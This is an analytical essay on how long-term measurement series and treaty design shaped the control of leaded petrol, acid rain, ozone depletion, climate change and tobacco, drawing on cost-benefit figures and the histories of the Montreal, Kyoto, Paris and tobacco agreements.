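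A long measurement series is of little use for showing a trend if the method changes partway through. The World Meteorological Organization put the average carbon dioxide level for 2025 at 426.8 ppm, according to EconoTimes' *Global CO2 Concentration Reached 426.8 ppm in 2025, WMO Says* (2026), while NOAA's figure was 425.62 ppm. Both are correct, because they average different stations. But the gap is more than half of a year's growth, so switching from one series to the other would show a jump that never happened. This problem is harder for people who track the abilities of AI systems, because the systems become too capable for the existing tests, which then have to be replaced.

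A baseline from before the dispute is valuable because neither side can have shaped it. Keeling, Likens and the first observers at Halley Bay had no policy to defend. The last condition, money from outside the regulated industry, was met less strictly. AIP's *Money for Keeling* (2024) traces the earliest support for carbon dioxide monitoring to universities, makers of industrial instruments and the military. *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025) lists BP and the American electricity industry's research institute among the funders. Their money doesn't seem to have biased the measurements. NOAA has run its own measurements at Mauna Loa alongside Keeling's since May 1974, so a sponsor would have had to corrupt two teams at once. A grant was also much less dangerous than the veto Ethyl held over what the Bureau of Mines published.

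Antibiotic resistance still has no comparable measurement series. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) only in 2015, 70 years after Fleming's warning. In its October 2025 report, WHO estimated that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, and that resistance had risen since 2018 in over 40% of the bacterium-drug combinations it tracks. But 48% of countries sent no data for 2023, and about half of the countries that reported lacked the systems to produce reliable figures.

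The set of countries also keeps changing, and grew from 25 in 2016 to 104 in 2023. If ten laboratories each find 10% of infections resistant, and ten more with a rate of 30% then join, the simple average doubles to 20% even though no laboratory's rate has changed. WHO's statisticians adjust for some of this, but they can't adjust for patients nobody tests. In poor countries, doctors often send a sample to the laboratory only after the first drug has failed, which makes resistance look more common than it is.

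### How easily they stop

Long series are hard to fund because each new year looks like a repeat of the last. Morgan and Keeling recall that a manager at the US National Science Foundation once demanded that Keeling's father make two discoveries a year to keep his funding. Continuous measurement at the South Pole ended in the 1960s, and a budget cut stopped the instrument at Mauna Loa for a few months in 1964. Decades later the foundation withdrew its support again. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reports that Ralph Keeling had to run the programme on about $350,000 a year, half his previous budget.

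Morgan and Keeling estimate that fewer than 30 people in the world do this work over the long term. Scripps and NOAA have also been the two central suppliers of the reference air that hundreds of other groups use to calibrate their instruments. If both stopped, the other groups could keep taking readings but would gradually lose the ability to compare them.

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a budget that would close the Mauna Loa laboratory and defund the rest of the government's greenhouse gas network, as Freedman reported for CNN. Congress refused, and was on course to give NOAA's research office $634 million instead of the requested zero, according to a CNN report carried by the Oregon television station KTVZ. The administration proposed the closure again for 2027. NOAA's head, Neil Jacobs, told a House hearing that much of the agency's internal research would move to other offices,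 but Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* found that the request would still end funding for Mauna Loa. That April, a pause in federal grants had already sent staff at NOAA's monitoring laboratory home until the money arrived on the 16th.

House appropriators rejected the closure in the summer, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. A Senate draft bill also rejected it in November, as Gerard (2026) reports in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*. Neither measure is law, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December 2026.

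Support for the measurements is wider than the politics suggests. The physicist William Happer, who thinks more carbon dioxide is good, told the journalist Andrew Revkin that he would maintain every existing measurement system. Revkin's *A Vital Challenge* reports that Congress usually reacts by asking whether the scientists aren't finished yet.

### Best measured, least controlled

Carbon dioxide has the longest and most careful record of any of these pollutants, and governments have done least to control it. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), by the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, builds on this to argue against the linear model, the belief that knowledge leads naturally to action. Scientists first measured CFCs in the air in 1971, and governments agreed to limit them 16 years later. Scientists had measured carbon dioxide continuously for 34 years before governments agreed to even a treaty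 without binding limits.

Grundmann also disputes the usual account of the Montreal Protocol, in which scientists agreed and governments listened. The report he considers perhaps the most important established that ozone was declining worldwide, but it came out in 1988, the year after the protocol was signed. He writes that even this report offered no consensus on the cause.

His deeper point is that measuring a problem doesn't always show how to solve it. Once governments had decided to act on CFCs, it was clear that production had to stop. Grundmann lists twelve policies that people have proposed in response to rising carbon dioxide, from nuclear power and carbon taxes to eating less meat and abolishing capitalism, and the readings from Mauna Loa don't show which to choose. He adds that scientists couldn't agree how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, with a likely range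 of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The UN's climate panel narrowed that range to between 2.5 and 4°C in 2021, but world emissions did not fall as a result, which is what he would have predicted.

Two cases can't show how much measurement matters in general, especially when they differ in cost, number of producers and almost everything else. Grundmann rightly argues that evidence alone is not enough, but he grants that the ozone hole focused policymakers' attention and that climate scientists got their subject onto the agenda.

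The timing of the other decisions supports a stronger claim than his. The United States banned most CFC spray cans before anyone had observed ozone loss, and set its first limits on lead in petrol before blood sampling for NHANES II began. So the first controls did not require a long series either. Long series became more useful afterwards, when officials could see whether a control was working and opponents wanted to weaken it. The carbon dioxide series has not yet been useful in this way. When the pandemic cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions by about 5% in 2020, the concentration at Mauna Loa rose much as it had the year before.

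## 1970 to 1996: why leaded petrol, acid rain and ozone depletion were controlled faster than climate change

By 1992, when governments agreed to a climate treaty without binding limits, the United States had cut the lead it allowed in a gallon of leaded petrol by 90%, passed a law to halve sulphur emissions from its power stations, and agreed with other countries to stop making CFCs.

People who ask why climate policy lagged usually compare it only with ozone policy. Comparing it with policy on leaded petrol and acid rain as well is a harder test of any explanation.

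### Leaded petrol

The United States first limited lead in petrol to protect catalytic converters, not to prevent lead poisoning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and smog-forming gases. From the 1975 models, most did so with a catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns those gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the converter, and according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), a single tankful of leaded petrol can be enough.

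American law let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if it endangered health or damaged emission controls. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) gives both as the agency's reasons for regulating lead since 1973. The damage to catalytic converters offered a way around Kehoe's rule because a converter's failure is easy to show, whereas the lead industry could dispute blood samples for years.

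The 1973 rule required large refineries to cut lead to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1980, and small ones by 1982. The limit applied to the average of all the petrol a refinery made, so a refinery whose output was half unleaded could put a full gram in each leaded gallon and still comply. In 1982 the EPA closed this loophole by setting a limit of 1.10 grams per leaded gallon.

Lead use still fell more slowly than planned. In 1985 the EPA expected 1988 use to be 35.7 billion grams, 67% more than it had forecast in 1982. About 16% of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was cheaper to buy. In March 1985 the EPA therefore ordered a cut to 0.50 grams of lead per gallon from July and 0.10 grams from January 1986. At that level, leaded petrol would cost more to make than unleaded, and drivers would have less reason to buy it for cars that needed unleaded.

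The agency's economists estimated the cost by running a model of the refining industry under the old limit and the new one, and taking the difference. They then compared that cost with five kinds of benefit.

| Effect of the rule in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less illness linked to adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's health and schooling | 600 |
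| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Refining costs | 608 |

The figure for children is based on 172,000 fewer children with blood lead above 25 micrograms per decilitre, at about $3,500 each for medical care and extra teaching. It leaves out any lasting damage, and any harm to children below that level. The blood-pressure figure is much less certain. Most of it comes from 5,160 avoided deaths among middle-aged white men, valued at $1 million each. The studies behind it were so new that the EPA did not rely on them when it set the limit. Without the blood-pressure benefits, the remaining benefits were still about three times the costs.

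Removing lead from petrol saved money even without counting the health benefits. Lead corroded exhausts and fouled spark plugs, so removing it saved motorists $1.1 billion on maintenance and fuel, well above the extra cost of refining.

The EPA also let refineries that cut lead early keep their unused rights for later or sell them to refineries that found it harder to cut lead. Schwartz and colleagues expected this to save about $200 million by the end of 1987. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles altogether in 1996.

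Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. In 2002 drivers in 117 countries could still buy it, including everywhere in Africa. That year UNEP formed a partnership with campaigners, governments and oil companies to get rid of it. The partnership paid for blood tests on children in Ghana and Kenya, published a study to counter the belief that unleaded petrol damages engines, and urged governments to import unleaded fuel if local refineries wouldn't make it. Sub-Saharan Africa was free of leaded petrol by 2006.

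The remaining countries took another 15 years to phase out leaded petrol. Innospec, the last company making the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algerian filling stations were the last to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021, though some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### Acid rain

American electricity companies made acid rain worse before they reduced it. To meet local air-quality standards in the 1970s, they built more than 400 tall chimneys, which cleaned the air in nearby towns by sending the sulphur tens or hundreds of miles downwind (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

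The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 aimed to cut yearly sulphur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below the 1980 level. They created a market in permits, called allowances, each good for one ton. The government fixed the number of allowances and gave them to power stations free. Every station had to measure its emissions continuously and hold an allowance for each ton or pay a $2,000 fine. It could sell spare allowances or save them for later years. The scheme began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, with a cap of 8.95 million tons a year.

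Suppose two power stations each emit 100 tons of sulphur and each receive 50 allowances. The first can cut its emissions for $100 a ton and the second for $500. If each cuts 50 tons, the total cost is $30,000. If the first instead cuts all 100 tons and sells its 50 allowances to the second for $300 each, the total cost is $10,000. The first makes a profit of $5,000, the second spends $15,000 instead of $25,000, and together they still emit 100 tons.

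Free allowances also helped the bill through Congress. Legislators could win over a doubtful state by giving it more allowances, without raising the total emissions permitted. The Senate passed the amendments by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21.

Sulphur dioxide emissions from US power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the country generated 25% more electricity from coal. Emissions reached the goal of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million by 2010. Emissions trading cost between 15% and 90% less than conventional rules would have, depending on which rules it is compared with.

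Congress acted on acid rain to save lakes and forests, and some economists predicted in 1990 that the benefits would roughly equal the costs. Schmalensee and Stavins report later estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, against $0.5 billion to $2 billion in costs. More than 95% of the benefit is to human health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in. This was unexpected, and most of the evidence that such particles kill appeared after the law passed. The benefits to nature have been small so far because acidified soil and water recover slowly.

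Cheaper rail freight accounted for about a third of the fall in emissions in the early years. Laws of 1976 and 1980 had let railways set their own freight rates, and by 1993 the cost of hauling low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest had fallen by more than half. Power stations were already switching to this coal before the market opened. Cheaper freight would also have reduced the cost of complying with conventional rules.

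The market later collapsed because Congress had not let the EPA lower the cap when new health evidence emerged. In 2005 President George W. Bush's administration tried to get the same effect by regulation, requiring many power stations to surrender extra allowances for each ton they emitted, and the price of an allowance rose above $1,200. Several states and electricity companies sued. In July 2008 a federal court struck down the regulation because the law required each state to stop polluting its neighbours, and unlimited trading took no account of which states were downwind. The price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. A replacement rule restricted trading between states, and by 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents. Power stations were already emitting far less than the cap allowed, so the collapse mainly hurt holders of saved allowances.

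### Ozone depletion

When Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, the United States accounted for nearly half the world's CFC use. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years earlier. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. The switch was easy because companies could offer roll-on deodorants and pump sprays using existing technology, as Grundmann notes.

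In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or electronics factories, where CFCs were harder to replace.

European governments refused to follow the American ban on CFC sprays. Britain earned a lot of foreign exchange from CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest makers. In 1982 even members of the US delegation to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. The next year the United States changed course and asked everyone else to adopt its ban, which would cost Americans almost nothing. The talks were still stuck at the end of 1984.

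Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in 1986 an international assessment predicted large ozone losses if CFC use kept growing. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had once told a Senate panel that the whole theory that CFCs deplete ozone was speculation, but in 1986 the company announced that it would support an international limit.

DuPont's reasons for supporting a treaty are still unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company had a reputation to protect. It also had a commercial motive, because the spray-can ban had restricted American producers but not their European rivals, and a treaty would bind both. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. DuPont probably had a head start in 1986, but not a finished product. The political scientist Robert Falkner reports in *The Business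 of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme only in 1986. It committed more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, after governments had signed the treaty.

Within the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted deep cuts in CFCs and the White House budget office opposed them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers broke the deadlock by finding that the value of preventing skin-cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even using the industry's cost estimate. In the international negotiations, the United States then asked for a 95% cut and the European Community offered a freeze. The compromise, in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, was a 50% cut by 1998.

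Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates, in 1985 dollars, of what the protocol was worth to the United States, along with projections of ozone loss.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
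| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times its costs by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had no reason to wait for others. But the ozone projections show that acting alone would mainly have delayed ozone loss. By 2100, the loss would have been almost as large as if the United States had done nothing, because production elsewhere would have kept growing.

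The benefits look enormous partly because the EPA counted deaths as far ahead as 2165 and used a low discount rate. Sunstein's rough global estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, stops at 2060 and puts the benefits at about five times the costs. The decision did not depend on these details, because the American benefits could have been a hundred times smaller and still have exceeded the $21 billion cost.

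A 50% cut was not enough to save the ozone layer. In March 1988, shortly after a NASA panel reported new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont endorsed a complete end to CFC production. The German manufacturer Hoechst followed that December. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in London in 1990, by which time ICI was interested in selling the replacements.

### National self-interest and the Kyoto Protocol

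The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below the 1990 level. Sunstein argues that the United States acted in its own material interest both when it led on ozone and when it refused on climate. Drawing on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, he puts the American benefits of Kyoto at $12 billion and the costs at $325 billion, in 1990 dollars. The benefits were so small because the treaty set no limits for China or India and would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. If the United States had complied alone, it would have paid the same $325 billion for almost no benefit.

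This explains why President Reagan, who was not known as an environmentalist, signed the ozone treaty after a unanimous Senate vote, while President Clinton never sent Kyoto to the Senate. It also explains why some countries found Kyoto easy to accept. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level. Its economic collapse had already taken them 30% below that, so it stood to make money by selling its unused allowances.

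Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* offers a similar explanation for why ozone depletion was controlled faster. The rich, high-latitude countries that emitted most of the CFCs also expected to suffer most from ozone loss, whereas the worst effects of climate change will probably fall on poorer countries nearer the equator, which can't afford to pay the large emitters to stop.

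In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Daniel Magraw, a lawyer who worked in the US government from 1992 to 2001, disputes both Sunstein's figures and his history. He argues that nobody could put a meaningful price on Kyoto. Scientists did not know how much the world would warm or whether ocean currents might shift abruptly, and economists could not agree on a discount rate or value the loss of a culture. Kyoto was also meant as a first step. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed they would cut their own emissions, so a calculation that treats the treaty as the final step misses much of its purpose.

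Magraw is right that the figures are fragile. Nordhaus and Boyer's cost estimates run from $91 billion, if all countries could trade permits, to $852 billion with no effective trading. At the lowest cost, the treaty would have paid for itself if the benefits were about eight times what they estimated, and an error that large is quite possible given the unknowns he lists.

Magraw objects on historical grounds that cost-benefit analysis did not play a strong role in American policy on Kyoto. He attributes that policy to a Congress hostile to regulation, an administration close to the oil industry and a Senate that had become unwilling to approve environmental treaties. When one of his staff asked President Bush in 2001 why he wouldn't sign, Bush reportedly answered that it wouldn't be cool. Magraw also points out that the Senate never voted on the treaty, although it is commonly said to have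 rejected it. The 95–0 vote came before the treaty existed.

Neither party politics nor the views of an administration that took office in 2001 can explain the Senate's 95–0 vote in 1997. The senators didn't need a formal analysis to worry about the American economy, and Sunstein himself claims little more than that officials acted on a rough sense of costs and benefits. Partisanship mattered later. In 1990, 87% of Republican senators voted for the sulphur market, but in 2009 only 4% of House Republicans voted for a similar market in carbon dioxide, which opponents called "cap-and-tax". The Senate dropped the bill the next year.

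### Enforcement, substitutes and tame problems

The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives more weight to how the treaties worked. If only some countries limit a pollutant, production tends to move to the others and raise their emissions, which economists call leakage. The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would have lost most of its customers, and the threat of this was enough to get countries to join.

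The Kyoto Protocol had nothing comparable. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, under a new limit that it would help to negotiate. Canada was 30% above its target in 2005, and its government gave up on meeting it.

Barrett's argument explains well how the ozone treaty spread to countries with less to gain. It explains less well why any country acted in the first place, since the United States banned CFC sprays nine years before the treaty introduced the threat of trade restrictions. It also has little bearing on American lead and sulphur, because a single government could regulate every refinery and power station involved. Barrett concedes that the starting conditions for ozone were unusually favourable. A similar trade threat would be much harder to use for climate change, because making almost any product releases carbon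 dioxide, and customs officers can't tell how much by looking at the product.

Another explanation is that CFCs had few producers, who could also make the substitutes. Five companies in four countries dominated world production, according to Grundmann. But having few producers doesn't always help, because the handful of companies that made the lead additive used their money and unity to block controls for fifty years. The two industries differed in who would profit from the replacement. DuPont could expect to sell new chemicals to its old customers, while Ethyl would earn nothing if refineries replaced lead by processing petrol further. Congress also controlled acid rain even though it came from thousands of generating units.

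The distinction between tame and wicked problems doesn't explain much about timing. Grundmann would call ozone a tame problem, because it had an identifiable solution and a clear test of success, and climate a wicked one. Both labels fit, but lead in petrol had an equally obvious remedy in 1925, decades before it was controlled. It is also easier to call a problem tame after somebody has solved it. In 1987 the electronics industry insisted that it could not do without CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards. The next year AT&T and a smaller company, Petroferm, announced that a naturally derived product could replace it. Falkner reports that world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

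The ozone case suggests that regulation helped create the substitutes for CFCs. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2025) argues against the common story that these substitutes were readily available before governments acted. To separate the Montreal Protocol's effect from any general growth in chemistry research, Dugoua compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. She found that the protocol led to a substantial increase in research and innovation on the replacements.

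Falkner agrees that the treaty pushed companies to innovate but thinks it can't explain why they responded so differently. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners faced the same treaty as the electronics companies. But they waited for the chemical industry to supply a replacement, and used more ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990 than in 1985. Companies' choices also affected the rules, because governments tightened the treaty as they saw what could be replaced. Regulation did less to create the alternatives to lead and high-sulphur coal, most of which were known before the limits came in.

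| | Leaded petrol (US) | Acid rain (US) | Ozone depletion | Climate change (Kyoto) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US benefits and costs, as estimated at the time | $7.8 billion against $0.6 billion in 1986 | Roughly equal | $3,575 billion against $21 billion | $12 billion against $325 billion |
| Who gains if the US acts alone | Mostly Americans | Mostly Americans | Americans, and everyone else | Hardly anyone |
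| Penalty for countries that stay out | Not needed | Not needed | Loss of trade in CFCs | None |
| Producers | Few additive makers, many refineries | About 3,200 generating units | Five main companies | Most of the economy |
| Substitutes when the main rules came | Extra refining | Low-sulphur coal, scrubbers to clean the smoke | Ready for sprays, unfinished for other uses | Costly or limited |
| One clear remedy | Yes | Largely | Yes | No |
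| Did early rules produce the substitutes? | Mostly no | In part | In large part | Too few rules to tell |

National self-interest best explains all four cases. The United States acted when it expected the domestic benefits to justify the domestic costs, and refused when it didn't. Several of the other factors matter because they change that calculation. A substitute makes action cheaper, for example, and a trade penalty makes staying out of an agreement more expensive. Acid rain fits least well, because the expected benefits only roughly matched the costs. But President George H. W. Bush had promised in his campaign to act, and free emissions allowances won over some opponents.

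Self-interest explains which harms governments controlled much better than it explains when they acted. Ghana and Kenya probably had good reason to give up leaded petrol in 1986, when the United States had nearly done so. They waited two decades, until someone had tested their children's blood and shown both governments where to buy the alternative.

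## 1979 to 2026: framework conventions followed by protocols

A government or company can change its mind about a harm within months, as DuPont did in 1986, but a treaty organisation takes years to build. Since the late 1970s, governments have often built one early by signing a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, institutions and reporting duties but leaves binding limits to later treaties called protocols.

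1. Countries that still disagree about the evidence sign a convention with aims loose enough for all of them. Members of the 1979 air pollution convention promised only to "endeavour to limit" pollution and to reduce it "as far as possible".
2. They set up a secretariat and a regular meeting, so nobody has to organise a new conference each time the science moves.
3. They report what they emit and share the cost of measurement, and scientists assess the results. Later bargaining can then start from figures that most governments accept.
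4. Governments that are ready for binding limits negotiate a protocol. Each country decides separately whether to ratify it, so a reluctant one can stay in the convention without accepting the limits.

### Four conventions and their first binding protocols

| Convention | First protocol to control the harm | Years between | What the protocol required | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 1979 | Helsinki, 1985 | 6 | A 30% cut in sulphur from 1980 levels by 1993 | 1987 |
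| Ozone, 1985 | Montreal, 1987 | 2 | A 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 | 1989 |
| Climate, 1992 | Kyoto, 1997 | 5 | Limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries | 2005 |
| Tobacco, 2003 | Illicit trade, 2012 | 9 | Licensing and tracking to stop cigarette smuggling | 2018 |

The climate negotiators agreed binding limits five years after their framework convention, a year faster than the air pollution negotiators. The delay came in bringing those limits into force, which took more than seven years for the Kyoto Protocol, compared with less than 16 months for the Montreal Protocol.

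The air pollution convention, usually known as LRTAP, began with 32 governments and the European Community. It has eight protocols, according to the *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), published by UNECE, the UN regional commission that hosts the convention. The earliest, in 1984, only funded the shared monitoring network and set no limits. The 1985 protocol set the same 30% cut in sulphur for every member. From the 1990s, negotiators gave each country its own target, using models of where pollution travels, what it damages and what it costs to control.

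By 2015 the convention had 51 members, and the region's sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen by 70%. It is hard to say how much of that fall the protocols caused. Britain and the United States stayed out of the 1985 protocol, and the countries with the best reason to join were those that already planned to cut emissions by 30%. The collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe after 1989 also reduced emissions.

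The tobacco convention does more than the table shows, because its members accepted some firm duties at the start. They had to put health warnings on cigarette packets within three years and, where their constitutions allowed, ban advertising within five. No protocol limits how much tobacco anyone makes or sells.

Climate negotiators eventually gave up on assigning emissions limits to countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every country to submit a plan and report on its progress, but each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. The agreement came 23 years after the climate convention, but its binding parts are mostly about procedure, like those of a framework convention.

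### How members tightened the Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed the Vienna Convention on ozone in March 1985, two months before the British paper on the Antarctic hole. Andersen and colleagues point out that the convention mentioned CFCs only in an annex, among many substances that might affect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol was also fairly weak at first, but it was unusually easy for its members to strengthen.

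Countries normally change a treaty by amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. The current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) still requires an amendment to add a new chemical, but it lets members use a decision called an adjustment to speed up cuts to chemicals already listed. Members try for consensus first. If that fails, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds all members, including those that voted against it.

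Members of the Montreal Protocol adjusted it seven times between 1990 and 2018. It originally required rich countries to cut CFCs by 50% by 1998. The adjustments changed this to a 75% cut by 1994 and a halt in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and for supplies to poorer countries.

The trade restrictions also helped to tighten the limits over time. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A country that joins the protocol but rejects a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals in that amendment, so it risks losing trade with each amendment it rejects. A non-member can keep trading if it shows that it obeys the limits.

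Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to comply. Since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has also paid the extra expense of complying, which the treaty calls "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory would cost $2 million with CFCs and $3 million with a substitute, the fund would cover the $1 million difference. A developing country that cannot comply because the money was inadequate can notify the other members, who suspend the non-compliance procedure while they decide what to do.

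Finally, expert panels review the limits at least every four years. Mostafa Tolba, then head of UNEP, set up the panels in 1988 and let them publish without political censorship. He also backed putting industry engineers on the technology panel, especially those from organisations that had pledged to give up the chemicals. These engineers were well placed to know which uses already had a workable substitute, and so how fast members could cut the chemicals.

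### The Kigali Amendment and the 2026 meeting

In 2016 members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which barely affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Consumption of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year. The treaty had contributed to this growth, because manufacturers had adopted HFCs largely to replace the chemicals it was phasing out.

Under this Kigali Amendment, most rich countries have had to keep HFC use 40% below a baseline since 2024, and must cut it to 85% below by 2036. Developing countries must make cuts of 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. That figure assumes HFC emissions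 would otherwise have nearly tripled by 2050, but national laws might have prevented some of that growth.

Members met again in Kigali in November 2026 and agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

The same meeting showed how much the treaty relies on honest and complete reporting. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, don't match what countries report. Members encouraged each other to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but they couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

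The treaty's definition of "production" also has a gap, because it leaves out chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. Factories are releasing more of these chemicals, including some CFCs, than scientists expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### What the climate and tobacco treaties lack

| | Ozone | Climate | Tobacco |
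|---|---|---|---|
| Can members tighten limits for everyone without new ratification? | Yes | No, each country raises its own target | No |
| Trade restrictions on non-members | Yes | No | No |
| Fund that covers the extra cost of complying | Yes | In part, from voluntary pledges | No |
| Expert panels that feed into revising the limits | Yes | A science panel that recommends no limits | No |

Climate negotiators also need every country to agree, and *Why we may never get a Montreal protocol for climate change* (Hope, 2014) gives this as one reason for their slow progress. Their annual conference in November 2026, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended without its main political statement (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

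Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the pact's collapse on the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They write for an advocacy network that is sympathetic to developing countries, many of which were willing to accept the weaker text. Members did adopt decisions on finance and adaptation. They also discussed reforming how the convention takes decisions, but failed to reach consensus on that too and postponed it to the next conference.

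The reporting half of the Paris system works better. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), the draft of the failed statement, reports that 167 members had submitted new national plans and 140 had filed their first progress reports. But the treaty does not penalize a country for leaving, and the United States left in January 2026. The closest equivalent to Montreal's trade rules is the EU's charge on the carbon in certain imports, which the EU introduced on its own and developing countries resent.

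The climate treaty would need more than better drafting to gain the Montreal Protocol's powers. A fund can cover every poor country's extra costs of replacing one family of chemicals, but replacing the world's energy supply costs far more. Hope notes that the United States could cajole other countries in 1987 in a way that no single power can now.

### Did the tobacco convention reduce smoking?

The best-known test of a framework convention's effect, *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019), found no worldwide effect. It used yearly cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which together smoke over 95% of the world's cigarettes. Nearly every country has joined the convention, 181 by 2019, so there was no good comparison group outside it. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened without the treaty,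 first by extending the trend from before 2003, and then by predicting each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development.

Neither method showed world cigarette consumption falling faster after 2003. In 2008 the average adult smoked about 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted, but the gap would have had to exceed 364 to be statistically significant. The results were much the same when measured from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year each country became bound by the treaty.

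The world average combines opposite results from richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies moved their marketing to places with weaker rules. If so, the treaty may have shifted some smoking from rich countries to poorer ones. Rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable, could also explain the increase.

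*Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 128 studies of the measures in the convention. Based on this and other research, Hoffman and colleagues accept that taxes, smoke-free laws, advertising bans and warning labels reduce smoking where governments fully apply them, but they question whether the treaty got governments to do so.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, found a more favourable result for 170 countries. They compared trends in smoking among people under 25, and in quitting among people aged 45 to 59, before and after each country ratified. Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer young smokers than if the earlier trend had continued, a reduction of 15.5%. The reduction was 28% in the 23 countries that also raised the tax share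 of the cigarette price by at least ten percentage points, compared with 11.5% where taxes rose less or not at all.

The estimate of 24 million is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 million to 47.6 million, partly because it depends on projecting a curved trend ten years ahead. It also leaves out China, which has about a third of the world's smokers and where smoking among young people rose after ratification. Removing China did not change Hoffman and colleagues' worldwide result.

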